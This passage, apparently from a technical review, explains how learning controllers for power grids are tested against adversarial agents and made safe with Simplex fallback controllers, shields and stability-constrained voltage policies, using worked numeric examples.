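|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Constant in one, changing in the other |
| 2 | A fixed script that repeats the recorded attack | Constant in one, changing in the other |
| 3 | A learning agent, with a different training algorithm in each phase | Constant |
| 3 | The same three kinds of learning agent | Changing |

With no attacker, the controllers held the median voltage at 1.0 pu. The script raised the median to about 1.1 pu, and with changing sunshine the maximum reached 1.146 pu, which all three learning agents matched. Two reproduced the recorded pattern, one clearly and one weakly. The third abandoned the pattern and found a different strategy, which Veith and colleagues consider potentially the most dangerous because it would give the operator less warning.

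That third agent is the study's best evidence that learning can go beyond a list of known events. The result is more striking because the reward was written to encourage the recorded pattern, but Veith and colleagues don't know what the agents would have done without that encouragement.

The study also shows a designed system failing when its assumptions did not hold, since the attacker's devices did not follow Zhu and Liu's rule. This is a good reason to test designed systems against learning attackers. The experiment included no learning defender, so it does not show that one would have held the voltage.

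The attacker and defender both learned in a later case from Vienna, where the project's industry partners included the city's grid operator, Wiener Netze. Many residents of one street drive electric cars, and if they all plug them in after work, they strain the local grid. Veith's team gave this pattern to the attacker, which quickly learned to use it against the grid. The defender had to develop a counter-strategy, the attacker responded, and they kept adapting to each other for some time. The team then converted the defender's policy into a decision tree and judged that the strategy made sense. The University of Oldenburg gives no figures for how well it worked. The case shows how local knowledge can direct training towards a realistic problem, but simultaneous charging is a known kind of event, and an engineer could have written a rule for it.

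### Why a robust agent must have a causal model

An agent that has only memorised which actions earned a reward can't be expected to do well in a new situation. If it knows what causes what, it can work out the effect of a change it has never met. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent can't be robust to a large class of changes without such knowledge. The theorem, which applies to agents in general, is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that learning can produce more than memorised responses.

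A causal model describes which quantities influence which others, and how strongly. It can therefore predict the result of an outside change, as well as which events usually occur together. Regret, written δ, is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. A local intervention is an outside change to one quantity, such as fixing it at some value or adding a constant, where the change doesn't depend on the other quantities.

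Richens and Everitt consider agents whose regret is at most δ under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. They show that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model from such an agent's policy alone. The model is exact when δ is zero, and when δ is small, its errors are at most proportional to δ. They also confirm the converse, that anyone with a good causal model can calculate low-regret policies for changed conditions without further training.

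The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose an agent decides each evening whether to start a reserve plant, which costs 1. If a certain line fails overnight while the plant is off, the loss is 5, so the best policy is to start the plant whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.2. The line never fails in calm weather, and in a storm it fails with probability p. An observer varies the probability m of a storm and tells the agent its value each time. If an optimal agent starts the plant only when m exceeds 0.4, then 0.4p must equal 0.2, so p is 0.5. The observer has learned how strongly storms affect the line from the agent's decisions alone. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.25, it may switch anywhere between m = 0.3 and m = 0.5, and the observer's estimate of p will lie between 0.40 and 0.67.

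Several premises limit what this means for a power grid. The agent must do well under interventions on every quantity that matters, which is very demanding. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. Real defenders rarely know this, but the assumption does not weaken the conclusion, since coping with unknown changes is harder and requires at least as much knowledge.

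Another premise is that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment on which its reward depends. Starting the reserve plant, for example, doesn't change the line's chance of failing. In voltage control, however, the agent's decisions change the voltage on which its reward depends, so the original theorem doesn't apply. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

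The class of changes considered matters most for unknown unknowns. Richens and Everitt note that some shifts are not naturally described as interventions, including those that change the set of variables. If a new dependence on another network adds variables to the problem, an agent's low regret under interventions on the old ones does not guarantee that it will perform well after the change.

Even where all its premises hold, the theorem shows only that an agent has a causal model if it is robust. To apply it to an ARL defender, an engineer would first have to establish that the defender is robust, which is the point in dispute. Training for reward does not ensure that an agent learns a causal model either, because, as Richens and Everitt point out, it can't learn one that its training data do not determine. If low voltage and generator trips always occur together in the data, for example,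 the agent may be unable to tell which causes which. It can experiment in a simulator to find out, but it then learns the simulator's causal relationships, which may differ from those in the real grid.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a sufficiently wide range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and gives algorithms for extracting that model from the agent's policy. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that a suboptimal agent cannot have a uniform performance guarantee over all goals. Engineers can instead certify its model for particular transitions (steps from one state to another) on which it performs well. For a grid, they might certify that an agent correctly predicts the loss of one transformer, without concluding anything about the others.

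### The same argument in telecoms

*Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) makes a similar case for the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. Engineers can design such a network for very rare faults if they know roughly how likely those faults are. But they cannot usefully estimate the probability of a disaster that nobody anticipated, or include it in a list of threats. The paper argues that because the network must still carry calls in a disaster, it has to adapt by itself, and that this requires learning.

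The paper then proves that ordinary machine learning is badly suited to the task, because it minimises the average loss, and an event's contribution to that average approaches zero as its probability does. Suppose an ordinary decision has a loss of 1 and a disaster, which happens once in a million decisions, has a loss of 10,000. Disasters then add only 0.01 to the average. A policy that ignores them but cuts the loss on ordinary decisions by 2 percent averages about 0.99, so it scores better than a policy that avoids every disaster and averages 1.00.

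ARL partly avoids this problem because the attacker makes harmful situations common during training. Matthiesen and colleagues, however, consider it futile to generate artificial data for unknown unknowns, and they are right about events that the simulator can't represent. For a known kind of event that is larger than expected, training against an attacker that repeatedly produces it is a reasonable remedy.

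They conclude that the network must go on learning while it operates. This is risky because an agent learns about changed conditions partly by trying things out, and it might try an unreliable setting that cuts off rescue workers during a disaster. They also cite research in which two widely used learning algorithms failed to adapt to severe changes. They recommend further work on causal models, partly because these could reduce the number of experiments needed. Their paper is theoretical, and they acknowledge that large language models sometimes cope with unfamiliar situations better than the theory can explain.

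### Learning across connected infrastructures

If failures spread from one network to another, the agents in those networks may need to learn together. Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, argue that they should learn without a central trainer. Their example is a city in which an agent at each intersection learns its own signal policy and exchanges summaries with its neighbours. If one intersection fails, the others can continue and adjust to the new traffic. The difficulty is identifying which agent's action caused which result. A queue may grow because of an intersection's own timing, because too many cars arrive from upstream or because the road ahead is full, and an agent that misidentifies the cause will adjust its policy incorrectly. The paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiments.

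In *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Hakke, Boker and colleagues (2026) trained three agents that represent a power utility, an emergency service and an agency that counters false news after a hurricane. The agents act on a model of ten linked quantities, including fear, cooperation and the availability of power. Each agent minimises its own cost function, which includes fear. In a simulation based on Hurricane Harvey, average fear fell by about 70 percent. When the researchers applied the same fitted parameters to Hurricane Irma, it fell by about 50 percent.

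The Irma result suggests that the method can transfer from one hurricane to another. However, the agents learn with the help of a known model of the whole system, and an unknown unknown would leave them without one. Hakke and colleagues also set how strongly each agency's efforts reduce fear and adjusted those values until the results looked plausible, so the 70 percent figure depends partly on their assumptions.

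### Weaknesses that supporters admit

According to the University of Oldenburg, an agent that starts from scratch needs several million simulation steps to learn a strategy that transfers to other situations. At one step every 15 minutes, one million steps would take more than 28 years on a real grid. The Oldenburg team considers field tests on a real grid hardly feasible at present and is discussing other uses for the system, such as crisis prevention. Starting from recorded incidents shortens the training, but someone has to prepare the records.

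The learned policy is also opaque. Veith's team found that agents sometimes learn things that make little sense, and it considers explanations essential before anyone uses such an agent in critical infrastructure. The team therefore now translates policies into decision trees, and it has since built a hybrid agent that includes a designed controller. Veith, Wenninghoff and Frost also acknowledge that someone could discard the defender and use a successful attacker agent against real infrastructure.

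The most awkward weakness is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when training continues. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so training on new data can overwrite what it needed for earlier situations. A defender that trains all winter on storms may get worse at handling the previous summer's solar peaks. The 2023 study identifies this as a risk for agents that learn from several misuse cases in turn, and the Oldenburg team counters it by training the network on old cases again.

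Forgetting is especially serious when the argument for learning agents is that they adapt. If an agent has to keep learning in operation, as Matthiesen and colleagues conclude, any update can remove a skill that engineers tested before they installed the agent. After the update, the test results describe an earlier version of the policy.

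## Combining them with a fallback controller

If engineers can't be sure that a learned policy will keep the skills they tested, they can still build the system so that losing those skills does little harm. Hybrids do this by relying on the learned part for performance and a designed part for safety. Engineers can prove things about the designed part without having to prove anything about the neural network.

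Eric Veith's group at the University of Oldenburg shares this view. According to the university, Veith sees very little room for error when a learning system runs critical infrastructure, and describes combining modern AI with strict guarantees as a research gap. The gap is narrower than that suggests, because engineers were building one kind of hybrid before deep reinforcement learning existed, by installing two complete controllers and switching between them.

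### The Simplex architecture

The idea of a fallback controller comes from factories where people were afraid to update the software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a better production process. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production.

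The usual protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. This helps when a computer breaks, but not when the program has a design error, because every copy has the same one. It also makes the program hard to upgrade safely, because the other computers outvote a new version installed on a minority of them, while a new version installed on the majority controls the plant even if it has a bug.

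Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture, in which the controllers are different and don't have to agree. It has three parts:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but which nobody has verified
- a fallback controller, which is simpler, performs less well and has been through verification
- a decision module, also verified, which determines at every step which of the two is in control

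The best-known version of the idea is in Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the approach as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

The untrusted part can be anything, even a person. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a patient, whom no one can verify, pressing a button for more morphine. In another example, engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they allow it only to rearrange the items, check afterwards that the list is in order, and set a timer. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct however bad the fast program is.

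A command to a power plant is harder to check than a sorted list, because often no one can tell whether it is the right command. Sha's decision module instead checks whether the fallback could still control the plant after the command, which is easier to determine. If it could, the module lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.

### Why the switch keeps the system safe

A learned policy might decide when to run a pump that raises the level in a water tank by 0.1 metres per minute. The tank overflows above 5.0 metres. The fallback controller turns the pump off, but the pump takes three minutes to run down and adds another 0.3 metres in that time. If the pump is running, the fallback can prevent an overflow only by taking over at 4.7 metres or below. At 4.8 metres the tank is not yet overflowing, but it will overflow even if the fallback turns the pump off immediately.

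The recoverable region, R, is the set of states from which the fallback can permanently keep the system within its limits. It lies inside the safe set S and is usually smaller, because physical systems take time to respond. If the decision module checks the tank once a minute, the level can rise by 0.1 metres between checks, so the module has to hand over to the fallback as soon as the level is above 4.6 metres.

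The proof is by induction over the checks. The system starts in R. At each check, the module calculates where the proposed command could take the system before the next check. If the system would stay in S throughout and end in R, the module allows the command. Otherwise the fallback takes over while the system is still in R, and by the definition of R it can keep the system safe from there. In both cases the system is in R at the next check, so the same argument applies for as long as the system runs.

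This proof doesn't rely on any property of the untrusted controller, which is why Simplex suits learning agents so well. The proof still holds if a policy changes with every update or forgets what it learned about summer solar peaks, so forgetting reduces performance but not safety.

However, engineers must already have a model of the physical system that is accurate enough to calculate R, and a limit on how far the system can move between checks. They also need correct measurements. Sha adds three requirements for the software. Faults in the untrusted controller must not be able to corrupt the fallback or the decision module, the fallback must run on time, and it must work correctly under every fault on an agreed list. Together, these requirements make up D, the conditions the guarantee assumes.

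Later work has tried to relax some of these assumptions. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, point out that physical damage can change a system so much that the old recoverable region no longer applies. They add a monitor that estimates how far the system has departed from its model, and switch to a more robust fallback when the estimate gets too high. Their proof still assumes that the damage has known bounds and that the sensors and actuators work. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the fallback beforehand and relies on run-time checks instead. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are physical systems controlled by computers.) A fallback can also be safe but slow. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, object that existing designs set no deadline for correcting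 a dangerous course.

The fallback also permanently restricts the untrusted controller, which may only take the system into states from which the fallback could recover it. Sha describes this for the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older Boeing 747. Under the new controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle. A learned policy on a power grid would face the same restriction, and a weak fallback would leave it little room to find better strategies.

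### A learned voltage controller in a microgrid

A microgrid is a small network with its own generation that can run on its own or connected to the main grid. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) used Simplex to protect a microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The untrusted controller was a neural network they trained by deep reinforcement learning to control the voltage of the solar panels. The fallback was a droop controller, the common rule that did badly in Zhu and Liu's test. A mediocre fallback is acceptable here if engineers can prove it is safe.

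Damare and colleagues did this with a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the system's state x that meets two conditions:

h(x) < 0 in every unsafe state, and h(x) ≥ 0 in all others

dh/dt ≥ −σ(h) while the fallback is in control

Here σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The second condition allows h to shrink to 0 but not below it. A system that starts with h above 0 therefore never enters the unsafe states while the fallback is in control, so all states with h above 0 belong to R.

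The decision module then has to determine whether h will still be above 0 one step from now if it accepts the network's command. It extrapolates h from its current value and rates of change, then subtracts the largest possible error. Suppose h is 0.05 and the command would lower it by about 0.04, with an error of up to 0.02. The predicted value is 0.01, but the true value could be as low as −0.01, so the fallback takes over. The module also hands over to the fallback if the system might leave the range for which the error was calculated. These checks are quick, which matters because the module has to repeat them every 3.2 milliseconds.

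In the original architecture, the fallback stayed in control permanently after taking over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network, as well as retraining of the network during operation. Damare and colleagues adopted both. Their module returns control when h is likely to stay above 0 for several more steps. This switch doesn't require certainty because the safety check keeps running and can switch back to the fallback at once.

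The tests used a real-time simulator that is standard in the power industry, and required the voltage to stay within 3 percent of its target. One test replaced the network with a crude controller that kept raising the voltage. The module took over after 127.4 steps on average, only about three steps before the voltage would have broken its limit at 130.2. This is a good result, because switching much earlier would waste most of what the network had learned.

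In three microgrid configurations, the network also brought the voltage to its target about 30 percent faster than the droop controller, and its average deviation afterwards was about a quarter as large. The fallback never activated during these runs.

Damare and colleagues then looked for small changes to the network's inputs that would make it act dangerously. From 100,000 starting states they found 8, 6 and 5 such cases in the three configurations. All 19 led to unsafe voltages with the network alone, and none did with Simplex. The theorem already covers every possible command, so the safety claim doesn't rest on these 19 cases, which would be thin evidence on their own. The tests mainly check that the software meets the theorem's conditions and that the mathematical model resembles the simulated grid. Voltages in the model and the simulation differed by at most 0.21 percent.

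Retraining also worked, though its success depended on how long the fallback stayed in control. The retrained networks still failed in some of the 19 cases with the shortest setting, but in none with the two longer settings, which produced more training data.

The theorem does not cover noise or uncertainty in the model, which Damare and colleagues left for later work. They also kept the battery from switching between charging and discharging during a run. The function h had 41 terms with one energy source and 92 with three, so calculating one for a national grid seems impractical.

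### One switch for each agent

Most networks have many agents, and a central decision module would bring back the communication problem that led engineers to use many agents. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives each agent its own untrusted controller, fallback controller and decision module. Each agent needs to know only its own state and its neighbours' states.

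Limits that depend on two agents at once are difficult to handle. Suppose two neighbours share a cable that can carry 10 kW. If they can't agree how to divide it, each could take 7 kW, believing the other will take less. Mehmood and colleagues split such limits in half, so each fallback controller may use up to 5 kW. This keeps the total safe without any messages between the agents, but it also rules out safe combinations such as 7 kW and 2 kW.

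Each decision module also assumes that its own agent and the neighbours will take the worst possible actions in the next step. In the tank, it therefore hands control to the fallback above 4.6 metres, even if the policy was about to turn the pump off. Damare and colleagues check the command the network proposes, so their system can switch later.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the whole system stays safe if it starts in the recoverable region and every agent uses this architecture. They also assume that all agents have the same physical model and measure their neighbours' states accurately. The proof would not apply to a system containing an attacker of the kind trained in Oldenburg, because that agent would not use the architecture.

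Their clearest result comes from a simulation of 15 robots moving as a flock. With the untrusted controllers alone, robots repeatedly came too close to each other before the flock settled, which took about 40 seconds. With Simplex, no robots came too close, the flock settled in about 18 seconds, and the fallbacks were in control only 2.47 percent of the time.

The microgrid test is less informative. It covered two seconds on a network with six buses, and all voltages stayed within limits, although they jumped at each switch. But the limits were very wide, from 0.4 pu below nominal to 0.2 pu above it. They also applied to each bus separately, so the agents didn't have to split a shared limit. The untrusted controllers just set power to its nominal values, without any learning. Damare and colleagues protected a learned controller on one device, and Mehmood and colleagues protected several designed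 ones, so neither test shows several learning agents running a grid together, each with its own switch to a fallback controller.

### An agent with two policies

The hybrid agent in *Imitation Game* (Veith et al., 2024) also has a learned policy and a designed one, but it chooses between them differently. Veith and colleagues wanted to solve two problems with learning agents, slow training and catastrophic forgetting.

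The learned policy uses soft actor-critic, a DRL algorithm that gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, so that it explores. The designed policy is Zhu and Liu's voltage rule. A component called the discriminator picks one of them at each step:

1. The agent reads the voltages.
2. Both policies propose settings for all the devices.
3. The world model, in the simplest case a model of the power grid, predicts the voltages that each proposal would cause.
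4. A performance function turns each prediction into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The discriminator updates a running average of each policy's scores, and the agent carries out the proposal of the policy with the higher average.
6. The learned policy trains on three results, which are the two predictions and what really happened.

The last step is the imitation in the title. Soft actor-critic can learn from actions that it didn't choose, so the voltage rule supplies it with sensible examples from the start. The agent also gets three times as much training data per step as an ordinary one.

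The score is the average of three numbers: the closeness of all voltages to nominal, the same measure for only the buses the agent can observe, and the share of the agent's devices still in service. For a single bus, closeness follows the same bell-shaped curve as the reward in the first attacker and defender experiment, but with σ = 0.032 and nothing subtracted. Closeness is 1 at 1.00 pu, 0.82 at 1.02, 0.30 at 1.05 and 0.01 at the limit of 1.10. If every bus is at 1.02 and all devices are running, the score is (0.82 + 0.82 + 1) / 3 = 0.88.

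### How the discriminator smooths the scores

A learned policy can make a good proposal at one step and a bad one at the next. If the discriminator followed every change, the agent would flap back and forth between the two policies. It therefore calculates

new average = y + (u − y) / t

where y is the old average, u is the latest score and t sets how slowly the average moves. Veith and colleagues do not give the value of t that they used, so take t = 20, which means that the average covers a twentieth of the remaining distance at each step.

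Suppose the voltage rule always scores 0.90. The learned policy has been scoring 0.20, then training improves it to a steady 0.98. Its average score rises to 0.51 after 10 steps and 0.70 after 20, and passes 0.90 only at step 45. Until then, the agent uses the rule, although the learned policy's proposals are better.

Suppose a policy that has scored 0.98 for a long time loses what it has learned, and its score drops to 0.20. Its average falls to 0.941, 0.904 and then 0.869, so the agent returns to the rule after 3 steps. A new policy needs 45 steps of good performance before the agent uses it, and this slow adoption and quick fallback are desirable on a power grid.

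But the agent is this cautious only because the rule in the example scores 0.90, close to the top of the range. A rising average takes many steps to reach that score, while a falling one soon drops below it. If the rule scored only 0.28, the delays would be reversed, and the agent would adopt the improving policy after 3 steps but keep the failing one for 45. The smoothing protects the grid only when the fallback is good, and a fallback is likely to score worst in unusual conditions.

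Smoothing also hides single mistakes. If the learned policy has an average of 0.98 and makes one proposal with a predicted score of 0, which would black out the whole grid, its average falls to 0.931. That is still above 0.90, so the agent carries out the proposal even though its world model correctly predicted the blackout. With t = 10, the average would fall to 0.882 and the rule would take over in time, but a proposal that put every bus at 1.10 pu, with a score of 0.34, would still get through.

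### The test on a medium-voltage grid

Veith and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated medium-voltage grid, a standard benchmark from the engineering association CIGRÉ. Every bus had a load and a generator that the agent could control, and the agent could observe the whole grid. The simulation took a device out of service if it violated limits based on the German grid code. The hybrid and an agent that used only soft actor-critic each ran for 5,760 steps, including training.

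The agent without a fallback broke limits while it explored and never reached the highest possible score. It didn't learn in time that having loads draw reactive power while generators inject it is self-defeating. The hybrid caused no violations, even during training. After a short warm-up phase, its learned policy outperformed the voltage rule, which Veith and colleagues attribute to the rule's good examples and the larger amount of data.

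This is encouraging evidence that a designed controller can make training faster and safer. It is weaker evidence of how good the finished agent is, because the learning agent used for comparison had trained for only 5,760 steps, and an agent that starts from scratch needs several million. The comparison also lacks a run with the voltage rule alone. If the rule would have avoided every violation too, the result may be due more to the rule than to the discriminator.

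The experiment did not test the protection against forgetting either, because it included no other actors in the grid and no changes in sun or wind that might have caused the learned policy to lose its skills. Veith and colleagues called their results preliminary and planned to add these conditions, as well as adversarial agents and better world models. No results from these harder tests seem to have appeared yet.

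### Two switches that check different things

Simplex and the discriminator design both have a learned policy, a trusted rule and a component that chooses between them, but they switch to the rule under different conditions. Simplex switches when waiting longer might leave the rule unable to recover. The discriminator switches when the learned policy's predicted reward has recently been lower than the rule's, which doesn't provide the same safety.

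A high predicted reward doesn't imply safety, even if the world model is perfect. In a grid where the agent controls all ten buses, a proposal that would put every bus at 1.02 pu, well inside the band, would score 0.88. A proposal that would put nine at exactly 1.00 pu and the tenth at 1.12 pu, outside the band, would score 0.93, or 0.90 if the model counts the tenth device as lost. The discriminator would favour a policy that kept making the second kind of proposal, whereas a Simplex module would reject such a proposal the first time it received one.

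The discriminator also predicts only one step ahead. When the water tank is at 4.8 metres, an overflow is already unavoidable, but the prediction for the next minute still looks fine. This matters less for the voltage task, because voltage responds to reactive power almost at once and the rule can usually correct it from anywhere in the band. It would matter more for frequency, or for a line that is slowly heating up.

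Veith and colleagues' approach has no proved guarantee of benign behaviour, although they write that it leads to such guarantees. Zhu and Liu proved that the voltages settle if the rule stays in control and its conditions hold. No theorem shows that the discriminator will hand control to the rule in time, or leave it there for long enough. Veith and colleagues observed no violations, but only in one simulated grid.

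The discriminator compares the two controllers' performance, which Simplex's decision module never does. Under Simplex, a policy that has lost half of what it learned but isn't dangerous can therefore stay in control indefinitely. The discriminator would replace it within a few steps if the rule was doing better. The discriminator also needs no recoverable region, so engineers can use it on grids where nobody can calculate one.

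Engineers could use both, with the discriminator selecting a proposal and a Simplex module checking it before the agent acts. They would then have to calculate a recoverable region for the voltage rule on the whole medium-voltage grid. That is a considerably larger job than calculating one for three energy sources, for which Damare and colleagues needed 92 terms.

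## Combining them by restricting what the learned policy may do

Simplex takes control away from the learned policy when the system nears an unsafe state. Engineers can also leave the policy in control and remove only its dangerous options. A shield does this at run time by blocking unsafe actions. For some tasks, including voltage control, engineers can instead build the neural network so that it can't represent a destabilising policy.

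### How a shield works

The water tank from the Simplex example is small enough to work out a shield by hand. As before, it overflows above 5.0 metres, and its pump adds 0.1 metres per minute until three minutes after the agent turns it off. The calculation has five steps:

1. Build a model. Engineers divide the system into a finite number of states and list every state that could follow each action. Here a state consists of the water level, in steps of 0.1 metres, and the number of minutes for which water would still flow in if the agent left the pump off. That number is three while the pump is running and zero once it has run down.
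2. Mark the unsafe states, which are all those above 5.0 metres.
3. Work backwards. A state is dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the system could end up in a state that is already marked. At 5.0 metres, a single minute of remaining inflow makes an overflow certain. In the next round, the calculation marks 4.9 metres with two or more minutes of inflow, and then 4.8 metres with the pump running.
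4. Stop when a round marks nothing new. At 4.7 metres with the pump running, turning it off brings the level to exactly 5.0, so this state stays unmarked.
5. At run time, block every action that could lead to a marked state. In the tank, the shield blocks "pump on" at 4.7 metres and above, and allows everything else.

The unmarked states form the winning region. From each of them, at least one action keeps the system inside the region, so the induction that proved Simplex safe also works here. In Simplex, a state is recoverable only if one particular fallback controller can recover from it. The winning region includes every state from which some sequence of actions would keep the system safe, so on the same model it is at least as large as Simplex's set of recoverable states.

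The environment is everything the agent doesn't control, and an absolute guarantee requires the calculation to treat it as an opponent. Consumers might draw water from the tank, for example, but the calculation can't assume they will. This assumption can make a shield impossible. If the tank had no drain and rain could add 0.1 metres every minute indefinitely, the backward calculation would mark every state. Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible.

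A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choices and replace any that are unsafe. Replacing actions works with almost any learning algorithm, but it can spoil the training. If the policy chooses "on" and the shield carries out "off", the training program has to credit the resulting reward to "off", or the policy will learn something false about "on".

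### What shields achieve, and at what risk

Könighofer and colleagues demonstrate shields with a simulated delivery drone that moves between the cells of a grid. In one test, it had to avoid a second drone, which the shield's model treated as if it were trying to collide. The shielded agent never crashed, even during training, and it learned the task much faster than an unshielded agent. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but it crashed many times first. Shielding doesn't always speed up learning, though, because an agent sometimes learns useful things from unsafe states.

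An absolute guarantee is often impractical, so engineers can build a shield that tolerates some risk. It blocks an action only if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps would exceed a threshold, even if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards. In a second test, wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone off course at each step. With a threshold of zero, the drone flew around a building. With thresholds of 3 or 5 percent, it took a shorter route between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward than it did with the zero-threshold shield or no shield.

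The threshold limits the risk of each decision separately, so the risks can add up. Suppose a risky action fails 10 percent of the time, a safe one never fails, and the chance of failure over four steps must not exceed 10 percent. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the agent could take only safe actions afterwards. If nothing goes wrong, the shield allows the risky action at each later step for the same reason. An agent that takes the risky action all four times fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A shield could track the risks an agent has already taken, but such a shield is hard to compute and tends to be more conservative.

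The other difficulty is the number of states. The time for the backward calculation grows only in proportion to that number, and current methods can handle billions of states. But thirty switches that can each be open or closed already have about a billion combinations, and including voltages in the model multiplies that number.

### One shield for each agent

Each extra agent adds quantities to the model, and each quantity multiplies the number of states. Verification is also harder if every agent sees only part of the system. Könighofer and colleagues point out that most verification problems for distributed systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

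*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) proposes splitting one large shield into many small ones. Its main example is a line of cars with automatic cruise control. Once a second, each car's agent decides whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. It observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Ten cars have ten speeds and nine gaps. If each quantity could take only ten values, the whole line would have 10¹⁹ states, while the three quantities that one agent observes would have 1,000 combinations.

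Calculating a separate shield for each car fails because no such shield exists for most cars. A car in the middle can brake to avoid hitting the car in front, but it can't prevent the car behind from hitting it. In the model, a damaged car stops and can no longer control its gap to the car in front.

Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this by putting the agents in order. The last car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee, without assuming anything about the other agents, that it will never hit the car ahead. The shield of the car ahead may assume this guarantee, so its calculation can leave out collisions from behind. It in turn guarantees that its own car won't hit the one in front, and so on up the line. The order prevents circular arguments, in which two cars' guarantees each depend on the other and both could fail together without contradicting either proof. Once engineers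 have calculated the shields, the cars don't need to exchange messages.

Separate shields took far less time to compute than a central one. For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, Brorholt and colleagues stopped calculating a single central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 percent complete. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine agents in a line of ten cars.

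Brorholt and colleagues' other example is closer to infrastructure. Ten chemical production units with storage tanks feed one another and two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the last two units must never run empty. One of those two can't meet its consumer's peak demand from its outside supplier alone, so the researchers had to build its shield on the assumption that the units upstream won't run empty either. Once they had added the guarantee against running empty for every unit, all the shields together took less than a second to compute.

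These are good results for networks with a natural order, such as a line of cars or a plant where material flows downstream. In a power grid, neighbouring devices affect each other's voltage in both directions, so it is less clear which agent could give the first guarantee. Mehmood and colleagues' method of splitting a shared limit in half is one answer, but it wastes capacity. Brorholt and colleagues also wrote the local guarantees by hand. They call finding them "an art", although they found it reasonably simple in both examples.

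### A voltage policy that stays stable whatever it learns

Voltage control is regular enough for engineers to build a guarantee into the policy itself. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, start from the same kind of rule as Zhu and Liu, whose adjustment is proportional to the voltage error, so a graph of it is a straight line. Feng and colleagues replace the line with a curve g that a neural network learns:

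q(t+1) = q(t) − T · g(V(t))

T is the time between steps. The curve is zero while the voltage is within 5 percent of nominal. Outside this band it must slope upwards (a monotone curve), so that a higher voltage always makes the device inject less reactive power or draw more.

The one-bus grid shows why this is nearly enough for stability. One step changes the voltage by −XT · g(V). If s is the average slope of the curve between the old voltage and the new one, then

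g(new V) = (1 − XTs) · g(old V)

As long as XTs lies between 0 and 2, each adjustment is smaller than the last, whatever the shape of the curve. The adjustments therefore shrink towards zero, and since g is zero only inside the band, the voltage returns to the band. If the curve is a straight line, this condition is the same as Zhu and Liu's.

On a feeder with many buses, X is a matrix, and the condition becomes

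−(2/T) · X⁻¹ ≺ ∂u/∂V ≺ 0

Here u = −g(V), and ≺ means "less than" for matrices. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and keeps falling until the system settles. This one measures the size of the next voltage change, weighted by X⁻¹.

The right-hand half of the condition requires only that every device's curve slopes upwards, so engineers can meet it without knowing X. The neural network represents the curve as a chain of straight segments and is built so that each segment slopes upwards, however training changes the curve's shape.

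The left-hand half limits how steep the curves may be, and the limit loosens as the steps get shorter. Inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, typically adjust thousands of times a second, so they will usually meet this limit. The tests used only one step per second, and Feng and colleagues checked the condition for every trained policy. On a feeder with 13 buses, the condition holds above 0.82 steps per second, so the margin is fairly small. When the steps are short enough, the proof holds throughout training and after any later update. Forgetting can then make the policy slower or more expensive, but not unstable.

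Learning helps because the best curve is usually not a straight line. Suppose X is 0.5, T is 1 and the voltage is 1.15, which is 0.10 above the band. A line with a slope of 1 halves the excess at each step. A curve could have the same slope for the first 0.04 of excess and a slope of 3 after that. Its first adjustment would lower the voltage by 0.5 × (0.04 + 0.18) = 0.11, to 1.04, which is inside the band. The response to small errors would still be gentle, and XTs would never exceed 1.5.

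Feng and colleagues compared the monotone network with the best straight-line rule they could train and with an ordinary DRL policy that had no restriction. They used 500 simulated scenarios on each of four test feeders:

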